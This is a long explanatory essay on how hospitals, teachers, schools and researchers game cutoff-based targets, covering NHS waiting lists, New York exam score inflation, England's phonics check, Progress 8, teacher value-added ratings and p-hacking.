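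In *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England*, Quinn, Bird and colleagues (2023) found strong evidence that too many general hospital trusts just met the 92 per cent target in every financial year from 2015/16 to 2019/20, when 128 to 139 trusts reported each year. This clustering continued for two years after fines of up to 2.5 per cent of a trust's healthcare income formally ended in 2017/18. Pressure from regulators and fear of a poor rating seem to have been enough to sustain it.

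In 2020/21 the typical trust had only 64 per cent of its patients waiting under 18 weeks, and the clustering was no longer statistically significant. Few trusts were close enough to 92 per cent for a few patients to decide whether they met the target. This fits the model in which people far below a cutoff do not try to reach it. The end of the clustering was not good news for patients, because the target had also stopped giving most hospitals a reason to shorten waits.

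Quinn and colleagues think the earlier cluster shows that hospitals concentrated on the threshold instead of improving generally. The data also fit other explanations. A trust at 91 per cent might have run extra Saturday clinics, which is real work, while one at 95 per cent might have let its waits lengthen. In *Targets*, an editorial on the study, Edwards and Black mention that hospitals may also find ways to exclude people from the list.

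The health service's interim goal for March 2026 was 65 per cent. NHS Providers, which represents hospital trusts, reports that the result was 65.3 per cent, on a list of 7.11 million. Another 33,000 or so patients who had waited over 18 weeks, less than half of 1 per cent of the list, would have lowered the result to 65.0. With a margin this small, the way hospitals decide who belongs on the list could affect whether the goal is met.

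Suppose a hospital has 100 people on its waiting list, 60 of whom have waited under 18 weeks. If it removes eight of the other 40 without treating them, the share under 18 weeks rises from 60 to 65.2 per cent. Removing them is legitimate if they have died, moved away, had the operation elsewhere or decided against it, because leaving them on would exaggerate the wait and waste appointments. It is manipulation if they still need treatment and the hospital removed them because they missed a letter or a phone call. In earlier years, nine trusts adjusted their lists inappropriately, affecting nearly 6,000 records. The cases ranged from junior staff following faulty procedures to what looked like deliberate misstatement, and five came to light only after outside pressure.

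A count of removals cannot show whether a hospital is correcting its waiting list or removing people to meet the target. Old entries are more likely to be out of date, so honest cleaning will also remove more long waiters than short ones. Telephoning a random sample of the people removed, or counting how many return to the list within a few months, would give better evidence. A jump in removals just past 18 weeks would also be suspicious, because an entry does not suddenly become less accurate at that point. If a health service pays hospitals to clean their lists, it should pay for each entry they check, because a fee for each entry removed would add to the reward that the target already gives for removing people.

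### A trial of average waits

In 2019, the health service began a trial that judged 14 English hospital trusts on the average time patients spent in the emergency department instead of on the four-hour cutoff. The trial compares a threshold with an average unusually directly, because both rules use the same records of how long patients stayed.

If hospitals were judged on the average length of stay, a doctor with a few free minutes would have reason to see the patient who has been there for nine hours. An hour saved for her would count as much as an hour saved for anyone else, and more than the few minutes saved by getting another patient out before a deadline. The spike at four hours should disappear, along with admissions made only to meet the deadline. But an average is a maximising target, so hospitals would have a reason to shorten every recorded stay, for example by leaving patients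 in ambulances or sending people home too soon.

If admissions without treatment fell and very long waits became rarer, while deaths did not rise, the trial would be strong evidence that the cutoff itself had caused some of the gaming. If hospitals merely moved the gaming to other patients, the trial would support the view that who controls the record matters more than the target's shape. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would need ambulance logs and patient surveys as well as the waiting times that hospitals record.

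The trial included only 14 trusts, which is few for measuring a change in deaths, and the pandemic changed emergency care within a year of the start. If the 14 trusts faced no fines while the others still did, they might also have gamed less for that reason alone.

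## Exam pass marks: does the cutoff cause the gaming, or the person marking?

New York's high school exams provide a clearer test than the hospital trial of whether gaming comes from the cutoff or from control of the record. Between 2011 and 2013, the authorities changed who marked the papers and when markers could revise a score, but left the pass mark at 65.

Pupils take the Regents Examinations in English, maths, science and two history subjects, with scores from 0 to 100. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system worked in the 2000s. A pupil needed 65 in all five subjects for a standard diploma. A lesser diploma required only 55, until the state phased it out for most pupils. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked everything, including the essays, and used a chart to convert the raw marks into a final score.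 Only the markers had the chart, so a pupil could not aim for exactly 65, but a teacher marking the paper could see how far short it was. In maths and science, schools had to mark a paper again if it scored between 60 and 64, but papers that just passed with 65 or 66 were not re-marked.

### One more mark on an essay

Dee and colleagues applied the bunching method to about 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They estimate that teachers inflated about 6 per cent of all scores, and 44 per cent of those close enough to a cutoff for a small change to matter. Teachers inflated scores at nearly every school, and the rate near the cutoffs ran from 24 per cent at a school near the bottom of the range to 56 per cent at one near the top. Andrews (2016) reports in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* that pupils taking the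 history exam were 14 times as likely to score 65 as 64.

The English papers suggest that teachers used second marking to get students over the pass mark of 65, not simply to correct mistakes. An extra mark on an essay usually added four points to the final score, which turned a 61 into a 65 but a 60 only into a 64. Teachers who were simply correcting mistakes would have raised some of the 60s too, partly refilling the gap at 64. But a score of 64 was, if anything, less common than the scores just below it. Teachers seem to have left a paper alone when one extra mark would not have made it a pass.

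Younger pupils in the city took tests that also had important cutoffs, but the state marked those centrally. Their scores showed no pile-up.

The inflation may have extended well beyond the cutoffs. *Manipulation in the Grading of New York's Regents Examinations* (Dee, Jacob and McCrary, 2011) cites a state review in which experts re-marked a random selection of papers from June 2005 and gave 80 per cent of them a lower score than the school had. The sample was very small. Most papers are not near a cutoff, so either teachers marked generously across the whole range or the experts were unusually strict. Looking for a pile-up of scores at the cutoff would not detect such general leniency.

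### Two reforms and an unchanged pass mark

In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the pile-ups. In May, the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers that fell just short, starting with that June's exams. In June 2012, the city tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools mark the papers, at about half its high schools. By June 2013, all of them used it.

| June exams | Schools that tried central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
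|---|---|---|
| 2010, re-scoring allowed | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, re-scoring banned | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in the first group only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | None detectable | None detectable |

The table shows the share of scores near 65 that teachers inflated. The ban on re-scoring removed about 80 per cent of the inflation, even though teachers still marked their own school's pupils. It probably worked because several teachers usually share the marking of a paper, and a teacher marking one question does not know the pupil will end up on 63. Whoever re-scored a paper knew the total and had a reason to look for two more marks. This resembles the model in which people choose how much to game after they know the result.

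The newspaper stories came out a few months before the ban took effect, so some of the fall in 2011 may reflect teachers' fear of exposure. That fear cannot explain why inflation disappeared in 2012 at schools where outsiders did the marking but barely changed at the others, since all the schools had received the same publicity and the same ban. Dee and colleagues found no sign that the city had picked unusual schools for the trial. They could not tell whether central marking would have been enough on its own, since no school had central marking while re-scoring was still allowed.

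These results strongly support the view that who controls the measure matters more than the target's shape. The cutoff still determined which papers teachers changed, and the stakes attached to it also mattered. Inflation at 55 declined as the state phased out the lesser diploma. By 2010 nearly every pupil needed 65, and teachers inflated most of the scores just below it.

### Teachers who gained nothing by it

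Schools had their own reasons to want more passes, since from 2002–03 they were judged partly on Regents results under federal law, and the city later began grading them from A to F. But inflation was already common before either system existed. Teachers inflated about 60 per cent of scores near the cutoffs in 2001 and 2002, compared with 42 per cent between 2008 and 2010. Schools graded D or F inflated 43 per cent, and those graded A or B inflated 42 per cent.

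In a randomised experiment, some schools could earn up to 3,000 dollars per staff member for meeting a target that depended partly on Regents pass rates. These schools inflated 41 per cent of scores near the cutoffs, compared with 44 per cent at schools without the bonus.

Dee and colleagues conclude, largely by ruling out other explanations, that teachers mainly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, though they admit that they cannot settle the question. Some of their evidence points to individual teachers rather than school policy. Schools that inflated scores a lot in one subject often did not in another, and a school's marking habits in a subject lasted from 2004–06 to 2007–09 only where the same teachers stayed. Teachers were also less likely to lift a pupil over the cutoff if the pupil had a record of bad behaviour or frequent absence, so they seem to have been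 considering the individual pupil.

New York's teachers altered the record because they cared about their pupils. This complicates the case for relying on people's conscience, which seems to have kept family doctors treating patients above the payment ceiling. Removing every bonus and school grade would not have stopped the teachers, because they wanted their pupils to get diplomas. Pressure on schools can still matter. In Atlanta, according to Andrews, teachers under intense pressure to raise results changed pupils' answers on multiple-choice tests.

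### What a false pass did for the pupil

The reforms also let Dee and colleagues study how score inflation affected pupils. They tracked pupils who scored around 65 before and after 2011, using higher-scoring pupils to estimate what would have happened without the reforms. They found that inflating a pupil's score raised the chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of taking the courses required for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, though this estimate is much less certain and could be anywhere from about zero to 20.

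The pupils who lose a diploma because of the reforms are not the ones who go on to advanced courses. Suppose the reforms leave 100 pupils with a fail when teachers would have raised their marks to a pass under the old system. About 50 retake the exam, pass within two years and graduate as they would have anyway. Another 23 would not have graduated even with the extra marks, because they fall short on some other requirement. About 17 never pass and lose a diploma they would otherwise have had. The last 10 go back over the material, pass, and take advanced courses they would otherwise have skipped. The increase in advanced courses came mostly from algebra, which pupils need for later maths.

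Across the city, score inflation produced about 1,000 extra graduates a year. This was still manipulation, because the extra points did not reflect any knowledge. But a pupil who leaves school without a diploma because of one mark suffers a real loss, and a teacher may reasonably think that is wrong. The study could not measure any harm to everyone else, for example if employers came to trust the diploma less.

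Teachers in Sweden seem to have made a similar judgement. Diamond and Persson (2016), in *The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests*, found pile-ups in maths test scores and conclude that teachers were raising pupils who had had "a bad test day". They found no discrimination by sex or immigrant status. The pupils whose scores were raised went on to get between half a year and a year more education, and there is some evidence that the weaker ones earned more. Because a higher grade does not itself teach maths, Diamond and Persson think it changed how pupils and their teachers saw the pupils' ability, and so how hard they worked. In New York, a fail made many pupils study the subject again, so a false pass could also harm them.

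When a teacher knows that a pupil usually does better than she did on a test, raising her score may make it more accurate. But teachers correct only for bad luck, which pushes up the average. Suppose two pupils both deserve 65, but by luck one gets 62 and the other 68. Raising the 62 to 65 corrects that score but lifts the average from 65 to 66.5. An exam board could correct both errors by having every paper marked twice, or by counting coursework for every pupil, instead of giving a second chance only to pupils just short of the pass mark.

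### Keeping the pass mark secret

England kept teachers as markers and instead hid the pass mark from them. In the phonics screening check, which began in 2012, children aged five and six read 40 words aloud to a teacher, who records whether each is right. Tes explains that half the words are invented so that children have to sound them out. A child needed 32 correct words to meet the expected standard. In the first two years, the government sent schools this pass mark with the test.

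Scores on the phonics screening test piled up at the pass mark of 32. A reader commenting on deevybee's *The new phonics screening test for children* (2012), a post on the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop's blog, observed that a chunk of scores from 29 to 31 seemed to have moved to 32 to 34. A later post, deevybee (2013), notes that there was no pile-up in a pilot in which teachers did not know the pass mark. One official report played down the pile-up as teachers using their judgement about children who might have been misclassified, and estimated that it affected about 4 per cent of results. Another acknowledged that teachers may have marked borderline pupils up.

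Since 2014, schools have learned the pass mark only after the check. The methodology for the Department for Education's *Phonics screening check attainment* says this was to stop the pass mark from influencing how teachers judged each word. Whittaker's *Phonics check needs rethink after data shows ‘something dodgy’* reported that the distribution of 2016 scores still rose steeply around the pass mark of 32, though less than in the first two years.

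Keeping the pass mark secret may make a teacher less likely to inflate marks. If she knows that the pass mark is 32, one generous tick is certain to turn a child's 31 into a pass. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 30, 31, 32, 33 or 34, the same tick has a one in five chance of making the difference, as it does for a child on any mark from 29 to 33. As far as she can tell, the chance of passing then rises gradually with each mark instead of jumping at 32, and a small chance of helping may not be worth a false entry.

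Generous marking also leaves no pile-up when each extra mark helps a little, so a smooth distribution is weak evidence that teachers have become strict. They may be giving every child the benefit of the doubt on a mumbled word. The share of children passing rose from 69 to 74 per cent in the first year the pass mark was kept secret. Better teaching could easily explain the rise, but it gives no sign that stricter marking held results down.

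The secret pass mark was also easy to guess, because it was 32 in all 12 checks from 2012 to 2025. The Department for Education itself described it as predictable. In 2026 it fell to 31, because some sets of words are slightly harder than others. Teachers who assumed it was still 32 would have kept raising 31s to 32, although 31 was already a pass, so a pile-up at 32 that year would be good evidence of guessing. In New York, the chart that converted raw marks into scores differed from exam to exam, so the passing raw mark would have been hard to guess. But the state gave the chart to the markers and hid it from the pupils, who could not have changed their papers.

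Timing is another weakness. The *2025 phonics screening check assessment and reporting arrangements* set the check for 9 to 13 June, with a further week for absent children. The government published the pass mark on 23 June, and schools had until 18 July to submit their results, so a teacher would have had more than three weeks to change a 31. Local authorities visit at least 10 per cent of schools around the time of the check, which is some deterrent. Collecting the scores before publishing the pass mark would remove the opportunity at almost no cost.

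### Teaching that serves the test

Outside markers and secret pass marks protect the accuracy of the score, but they do nothing about effort diversion, because a child who has spent the spring practising invented words really can read more of them.

*Reading the data* (Campbell and Kelly, 2024) reports a survey in which 27 per cent of teachers said the phonics check led to the neglect of other important parts of the curriculum. Another 15 per cent said it encouraged them to concentrate on the most important things. In the fortnight before the check, the most common amount of lesson time for phonics was 30 to 60 minutes a day.

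Extra phonics would be worth the time if it made children better readers. The share of children passing the check rose from 58 per cent in 2012 to 74 per cent in 2014. Across the same cohorts, the share meeting the expected standard in their teachers' broader reading assessments at age seven rose only from 89 to 91 per cent. That figure had little room to rise, and it had been climbing just as fast before the check began. Campbell and Kelly found no evidence that the check had improved reading at seven or at eleven, but they could not rule it out, because every school in England started in the same year and there was no comparison group.

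The government has since said it wants 90 per cent of children to pass. FFT Education Datalab calculated that reaching this in 2024 would have required passes from children who had scored anywhere from 14 to 31, so coaching those on the borderline would not be enough. It suggested that a target for the average mark might have been better. Teachers would then have as much reason to help a child who can read 14 words as one who can read 31. As long as they mark their own pupils, they would also have a reason to mark every word generously.

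## School measures without a pass mark: does the gaming stop?

Secondary schools in England and many American school systems have tried something like the average-mark target that FFT Education Datalab suggested for phonics. They adopted measures that credit every pupil's progress, partly because pass rates had given teachers a reason to concentrate on a few pupils.

### Bubble kids

From 2002, the No Child Left Behind Act required American states to judge schools by the share of pupils who reached a "proficient" score. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) compared Chicago fifth-graders, aged about 11, who sat the state test in 2002 with fifth-graders from the year before with similar earlier scores. Pupils in the middle of the range made clear gains in reading and maths. Those who had started lowest gained nothing, and the evidence on those who had started highest was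 mixed.

Chicago had introduced a similar scheme in 1996 with a similar result, and the required standard was harder in some grades and years than in others. This makes it less likely that something else favoured average pupils, such as a textbook pitched at their level. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of standard determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities. In their presentation of the study, they quote a teacher from press reports who was told to "cross off the kids who would never pass", then those who would pass if they took the test tomorrow, and to work with whoever was left.

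Booher-Jennings (2005), in *Below the bubble*, found the same sorting in a Texas elementary school. Teachers diverted help to "bubble kids", the pupils they thought were close to passing. The school also referred more children for special education, which could remove their scores from its rating. The extra help was effort diversion, but referring a child who did not need special education was closer to manipulation, like a family doctor excluding a patient without good grounds.

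### Making every point count

A *value-added measure* scores a school or teacher on pupils' progress compared with that of similar pupils. The expected score for each pupil is the average that pupils elsewhere achieved after starting from the same earlier results, and

value added = average of (actual score − expected score)

Suppose a class has five pupils and the test has a pass mark of 50.

| Pupil | Expected score | Actual score | Difference | Passed? |
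|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 25 | 29 | +4 | No |
| Ben | 38 | 36 | −2 | No |
| Carla | 48 | 51 | +3 | Yes |
| Dev | 60 | 59 | −1 | Yes |
| Ella | 80 | 81 | +1 | Yes |

The pass rate is 60 per cent. Carla's step from 49 to 50 adds 20 percentage points to it, while Amy's four extra points add nothing. The differences add up to 5, so the value added, which is their average across the five pupils, is 1. One more point from any pupil would raise it to 1.2, so the reward rises at a constant rate, like the saleswoman's flat commission.

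Even when every point earns the same reward, a teacher who wants the highest score will spend her time where a point takes the least work. That might be with Ella, who learns quickly, rather than with Amy.

Value added also depends on two test results instead of one. A school that assessed its own pupils at the start could raise its score by marking them too low, so someone outside the school has to control both tests.

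### What schools did under Progress 8

For years, the main measure of an English secondary school was the share of its 16-year-olds who got a C or above in at least five GCSE exams, including English and maths. The *Secondary school accountability consultation* (2013) proposed changing how the government measured schools, and in 2016 the main measure became Progress 8, which is value-added.

Progress 8 adds up a pupil's grades in eight subject slots. English and maths count double, so the total counts ten grades. Three of the other slots are for traditional academic subjects and three are open (Mattock, 2026, *New consultation on accountability looks to shake up Progress 8*). A pupil's expected total is the average for pupils with the same test results at the end of primary school. The pupil's score is the actual total minus the expected total, divided by ten, so a pupil with an expected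 total of 40 who gets 43 scores +0.3. The school's score is the average over its pupils. Outside examiners mark most of the work, so teachers have much less control over the grades than New York's teachers had.

Moving a pupil from grade 2 to grade 3 now adds as much to a school's score as moving her from 4 to 5, so schools have less reason to concentrate on borderline pupils. It is harder to tell how much teachers changed what they did, because every school switched at once, leaving no unaffected schools for comparison, and new exams with a new grading scale arrived the following year. One of the three headline measures is still a pass rate, the share of pupils with grade 5 or above in both English and maths, according to the exam board AQA (2026). A school that cares about this measure still has a reason to favour a pupil on a 4.

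Schools also faced a cutoff. In the first years of Progress 8, the government could intervene in a school that scored below −0.5 if the shortfall was too large to be chance.

The open slots gave schools an easy way to raise their scores. Many entered pupils for the European Computer Driving Licence, a qualification in basic computer skills that some schools taught in a few days. According to FFT Education Datalab, more than 100,000 pupils took it in 2016, and they typically got the equivalent of an A although their GCSE grades averaged about a C. If a whole year group gets a 7 in one open slot where it would otherwise have got a 4, the school's score rises by 0.3, a large gain when −0.5 counts as failure. But the advantage shrinks once most schools enter their pupils, because the expected totals come from other schools' results and rise with them. The government stopped counting the qualification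 from 2018.

A school could also improve its average by losing pupils. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, found that about 19,000 pupils, or about 4 per cent of the year group, left their state school between January 2016 and January 2017, in the run-up to their GCSEs. Around half of them did not reappear at another state school. Many will have moved abroad, gone to a private school or left for other reasons unrelated to league tables. Inspectors call it *off-rolling* when a school removes a pupil mainly for its own benefit, and a count of departures cannot show how often that happened.

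Neither practice began with Progress 8. Under the old measure, some vocational courses had counted as four good GCSEs, and every pupil who missed the five grades lowered the school's share by the same amount. Progress 8 changed which pupils lower a school's result most. A pupil with modest primary results who does as well as expected scores 0, while a pupil with an expected total of 70 who stops attending and sits no exams scores −7, which takes 0.07 off the average of a school with 100 pupils. Seven such pupils could bring an otherwise average school almost to −0.5.

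In 2018 the government limited how much one pupil's score could count against a school, which reduces what a school gains by removing a pupil in crisis. But, much as with a pass mark, a small improvement by a pupil far below the limit does not raise the school's score.

### Progress 8 at the end of 2026

Pupils who took their GCSEs in 2025 or 2026 have no Progress 8 score, because the pandemic cancelled the primary school tests that would have measured their starting points. The government's tables instead rank academy trusts, which run groups of schools, by raw GCSE results. Schools Week's *Grammars shine in 'unfair' MAT league tables* (2026) reports that two of the top three trusts now run grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, up from none the year before. One trust climbed from 188th to 28th, and another that had usually been in the top 20 came 60th. Some of these trusts may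 have improved or slipped, but most of the changes in rank must come from comparing pupils with different starting points. A raw average has no pass mark either, and schools gain from admitting pupils who already do well.

In February 2026 the government proposed changing what Progress 8 rewards. It would keep the slots for English and maths, reserve two for science and make the other four "breadth" slots. According to Schools Week's *DfE ignores Francis review and proposes sweeping Progress 8 reform*, pupils would have to fill the breadth slots from at least two of three categories (humanities, creative subjects and languages), starting with the GCSEs they sit in 2029. In October, Booth (2026) reported in *Delay to Progress 8 reforms could hinder GCSE choices* that a decision due in the summer was late.

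The government published its updated plans on 30 November, alongside a draft national curriculum. Gopal (2026), in *The Lead Untangles*, lists four areas from which pupils would choose at least two, the fourth being technical and vocational learning. The Department for Education's *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026) still calls the changes to Progress 8 "proposed". Two days later, the schools minister promised to watch their effects amid concern that humanities would suffer (Kenney, 2026, *DfE to ‘carefully monitor’ progress 8 reforms, minister says*).

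LBC's *Labour launches curriculum shake-up including speaking lessons and classes on spotting misinformation* quotes critics who fear that schools will steer disadvantaged pupils away from academic subjects. A school has a reason to do this only if a typical pupil can expect better grades in other subjects. The wider choice gives schools little to exploit if a 6 in a new vocational GCSE takes as much work as a 6 in history. If the vocational 6 is easier to get, schools will probably exploit it as they did the computer licence.

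The government also intends to change its school labels, which now depend on whether a school's score is clearly different from the national average. Schools Week's *DfE set to ditch 'average' labels for school progress scores* reports that the government would instead group schools by rank, perhaps into five equal bands, starting with primary schools in December 2026. At the cutoffs between bands, one pupil's result could change a school's label. Schools would find these cutoffs hard to aim for, because their rank depends on other schools' results, which they cannot see in advance.

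The same plans include an additional score for pupils who enter secondary school behind their peers. It would start from maths, English and the pupil's best subject, recalculate her progress with each further subject she sat, and keep the highest figure. An extra exam could never lower the score, so schools would have one fewer reason not to enter a weak pupil.

### Judging American teachers by value added

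From about 2010, with encouragement from federal grants, many American states used value-added scores to rate individual teachers. A teacher's class is much smaller than a school's year group, so luck matters more. Suppose that luck moves each pupil's score with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a class of 25, the standard deviation of the average due to luck is 10/√25, or 2 points. If real differences between teachers also have a standard deviation of about 2 points, half the variation in the scores is luck, and an exactly average teacher will land in the bottom fifth in about 12 years out of 100. In a simulation for the US Department of Education, Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang estimated that comparisons of a teacher with the average would be wrong about 35 per cent of the time with one year of data and 25 per cent with three.

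More years of data reduce the effect of luck but not bias. Bias arises when a head teacher gives some teachers pupils who will progress faster for reasons that earlier scores do not capture. Jesse Rothstein, an economist, tested for this in North Carolina and found that fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect how much their pupils had learned in fourth grade. Since teachers cannot affect what pupils learned before they met, the classes must have differed in ways the method had missed. Raj Chetty and colleagues reached a more favourable result. When teachers moved to a new grade or school, scores there changed by about as much as the teachers' records predicted. Pupils of teachers with high value added also went on to earn more as adults.

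The two findings are more compatible than they seem, because classes can differ without distorting most teachers' scores by much. But Chetty and colleagues studied a period when little depended on value-added scores. Once jobs depend on them, a teacher has a reason to ask for pupils who had a bad day on last year's test, since those pupils' scores will probably recover without her help.

She also has a reason to coach. Brian Jacob found that the maths gains after Chicago's 1996 reform were not matched on a separate, low-stakes state test, so much of the improvement seems to have been specific to the high-stakes test. That reform used cutoffs, but value added also rewards coaching, and does so for every pupil. A teacher who adds three points to each score by drilling likely questions raises her value added by three, just as she would by teaching the subject better.

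Value-added scores can leave a clue to gaming that pass rates do not. If gains from gaming fade over the summer, the next teacher gets pupils whose expected scores are too high, and her own value added falls. An inspector could look for teachers whose pupils regularly slip back the following year, although ordinary learning fades too.

Many authorities then turned the continuous score back into grades, which brought back pass marks. Washington, DC combined value added with classroom observations and dismissed teachers whose ratings were too low. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff found that teachers just below the cutoff for a dismissal warning left more often than those just above it, and those who stayed improved more. Texas now gives whole schools letter grades, according to the Bush Center's *Two minute take 2026 Texas school and district report cards*. The higher of a school's achievement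 and progress scores makes up 70 per cent of its rating. A rating of 70 earns a C and 69 a D, and after five unacceptable years in a row the state must either pursue closing the school or replace the district's elected board.

### Pay for percentile

Neal (2010), in *Aiming for Efficiency Rather than Proficiency*, argued against proficiency targets, and he and Gadi Barlevy designed an alternative called *pay for percentile*. It compares each pupil with a group of pupils from other schools who started the year with similar scores. The teacher earns a bonus for each one her pupil outscores at the end of the year. If the group has 100 members and the bonus is 2 dollars, a pupil who outscores 60 of them earns the teacher 120 dollars, whether the pupil started near the top or the bottom.

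The bonus depends only on rank, so the examiners can write an entirely new test each year without making its scores comparable with last year's. Comparable scores usually require similar questions, and similar questions make coaching from old papers worthwhile. Barlevy and Neal also show that, under certain conditions, the right bonus leads teachers to give every pupil the best amount of effort. The design does not protect untested subjects, and it cannot stop teachers who run the test themselves from altering answers.

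Teachers might also gain when weak pupils drop out, unless the rules count a pupil who leaves as outscoring nobody. In rural Uganda, schools often encouraged weak pupils to drop out before the leaving exam. When researchers there offered sixth-grade teachers pay for percentile in a randomised trial, fewer pupils dropped out, although maths scores did not rise overall.

Two other trials compared pay for percentile with different ways of paying teachers. In 216 schools in western China, it raised scores more than bonuses for the class average or for average gains, and pupils of all levels benefited. In Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti and colleagues compared it with a scheme that paid for each pupil who reached set levels of skill. The threshold scheme raised learning at least as much, and there were signs that pay for percentile mainly helped the strongest pupils. Teachers may have found a list of skills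 easier to act on than a contest against pupils they would never meet. Because the scheme had several levels, most pupils were also near one of them, which is less likely with a single pass mark.

### Looking for gaming without a spike

Progress measures have no pass mark for results to bunch around, so the known cases of gaming in England came to light instead through a surge in entries for one qualification and gaps in school rolls. Coaching that raises every score a little would not show up in either.

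Schools probably neglected pupils far from the pass mark less, since they had less to gain from it. The other gaming seems mostly to have shifted rather than stopped. Choosing easy qualifications and removing pupils who would lower the results could raise a school's score under both pass-mark and progress measures, and progress measures gave schools a reason to do this with more pupils. Whether the total amount of gaming fell is unknown.

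A trial could test this by randomly assigning schools to be judged on either a pass rate or a value-added score, with the same exam, money and sanctions for both groups. Researchers would follow every pupil enrolled at the start, including those who later left, and give a sample of them a second test that teachers had not seen and that carried no reward. Gains on the exam that did not appear on the second test would indicate coaching or manipulation, and sorting those gains by pupils' starting scores would show whose results the schools had inflated. The Tanzanian trial came closest, but it was designed to measure learning rather than gaming, and no school risked closure over its results.

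## Statistical significance: a cutoff that can be tried again and again

A scientist whose result just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance can analyse the same data again that afternoon without telling anyone about the first attempt, whereas a New York pupil who scores 64 has to wait for the next exam session to try again, and her school knows that she failed.

The pass mark applies to the *p-value*, which is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were really no effect. Suppose a man claims he can make a coin land heads by concentrating, and 100 tosses give 61 heads. A fair coin would land at least that far from 50, in either direction, about 3.5 per cent of the time, so the p-value is 0.035. With 60 heads it would be 0.057. In many fields, researchers call a result *statistically significant* if its p-value is 0.05 or lower, so 61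 heads pass and 60 fail. The p-value is a measure, like a waiting time, while the goal is to find out what is true. A result of 61 heads passes, but it is poor evidence that anyone can move coins by thought.

Researchers have an incentive to meet the 0.05 cutoff, though no ministry or inspectorate enforces it, because journals prefer significant results and universities hire and promote people who publish in journals. Researchers usually collect the data, choose the analysis and calculate the p-value themselves, so they have at least as much control over their results as New York's teachers had over their pupils' scores.

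### Twenty tries

If there is no effect, a test still comes out significant 5 per cent of the time. The chance that *k* independent tests all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so

chance of at least one pass = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

With 5 tries the chance is 23 per cent, and with 20 it is 64 per cent.

A researcher studying whether a vitamin improves memory could find 20 tries without collecting new data. She could drop the oldest volunteers, look only at women, adjust for education, or use the second memory test instead of the first. These tries share most of their data, so the chance of a false pass rises more slowly than the formula for independent tries gives. If she tests all the data so far after each of five equal batches of volunteers and stops as soon as she gets a pass, the chance of a false pass is about 14 per cent instead of 23.

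Running 20 analyses is not gaming if the researcher reports all 20, because readers can then see that one success is about what luck would produce. She can also divide the 0.05 cutoff by 20 and require a p-value of 0.0025 or less from each test, which brings the chance of any false pass back to about 5 per cent. She is gaming the cutoff if she reports the one success as if it were the only analysis she had planned. This is called *p-hacking*, and it is a form of manipulation because it changes the reported p-value without changing the vitamin's effect.

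Selective publication can produce the same misleading evidence without any p-hacking. Suppose 20 laboratories each run one honest test of a useless vitamin, and one gets a p-value of 0.03. If only that result is published, readers see the same evidence as if one researcher had tried 20 times and reported only the success. The two problems need different remedies, because a rule against hidden analyses would not get the other 19 results published.

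### Too many results just below 0.05

Masicampo and Lalande (2012), in *A peculiar prevalence of p values just below .05*, collected 3,627 p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 from a year's issues of three leading psychology journals. The number of p-values should fall smoothly as p rises. They fitted a smooth curve and found about 99 more values between 0.045 and 0.050 than it predicted. In the other intervals of the same width, the curve's predictions were off by about 19 values on average. An assistant who did not know what Masicampo and Lalande were looking for rechecked one of the journals and found the same excess.

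The psychologist Daniël Lakens, in *What p-hacking really looks like*, objected to fitting a single curve to both sides of the cutoff. If journals reject many results above 0.05, the number of published results drops suddenly there, and the curve will be too low just below the cutoff. In the terms of the bunching method, the missing results may have gone unpublished instead of moving below the cutoff. Lakens simulated a literature in which half the results above 0.05 went unpublished and 616 false positives came from p-hacking. The simulated results closely resembled the real data and had no noticeable peak below 0.05. He also found that the assistant's striking spike did not appear in Masicampo and Lalande's own figures for the same journal.

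In Lakens's simulations, p-hacking added many more false positives with p-values between 0.01 and 0.045 than between 0.045 and 0.05, because a researcher who keeps trying will often get a p-value well below the cutoff. A smooth distribution of p-values therefore does not show that researchers are behaving well.

Some of the excess comes from rounding. *Distributions of p-values smaller than .05 in Psychology* covers 258,050 test results from 30,710 articles in eight journals. In three of the journals, the reported p-values had a bump just below 0.05, but it disappeared when they were recalculated from the other figures in the articles. Rounding 0.054 down to 0.05 is still manipulation, and it is easier than running another analysis.

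Computers have made much larger searches possible. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, used a program to extract p-values from open-access papers across the sciences, and compared the number between 0.045 and 0.05 with the number between 0.04 and 0.045. They concluded that p-hacking was widespread but had a weak effect compared with the real effects scientists were measuring. They thought it probably did not drastically change the conclusions of *meta-analyses*, which combine many studies of the same question.

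A program cannot easily identify which p-values matter. According to *Problems in using p-curve analysis and text-mining to detect rate of p-hacking*, the approach's main weakness is lack of control over which values enter the analysis. A paper may give one p-value for the vitamin's effect and another for the difference in age between the two groups, and its authors have no reason to push the second below 0.05. Many of the extracted values also appear without a test statistic (*Reanalyzing Head et al. (2015)*), so nobody can recalculate them to check for rounding. Head and colleagues' data are therefore better evidence of an unusual pattern near 0.05 than of how many researchers cause it.

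### Economists' choice of method

In economics, the pattern is harder to blame on journals alone. *Star Wars*, a 2016 paper by Abel Brodeur and three other economists, examined 50,000 tests published in three top journals between 2005 and 2011. P-values above 0.25 were plentiful, those between 0.25 and 0.10 were scarce, and those just below 0.05 formed a bump. A journal that simply preferred low p-values would have rejected even more of the results above 0.25. The economists suggest that researchers with a p-value of about 0.15 looked for another reasonable analysis that would pass, while those with 0.60 gave up. They estimate that the missing tests amount to 10 to 20 per cent of those that narrowly passed. In April 2026, Roodman, Brodeur and colleagues published *Corrigendum*, which corrected errors in the paper's reasoning and code, with minor effects on its conclusions.

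In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) then asked whether the problem depends on how economists study cause and effect. They collected 21,740 tests from 684 articles that 25 journals published in 2015 and 2018, and sorted them by method. The table compares how many tests just passed and how many just failed, among those with p-values from about 0.03 to 0.08.

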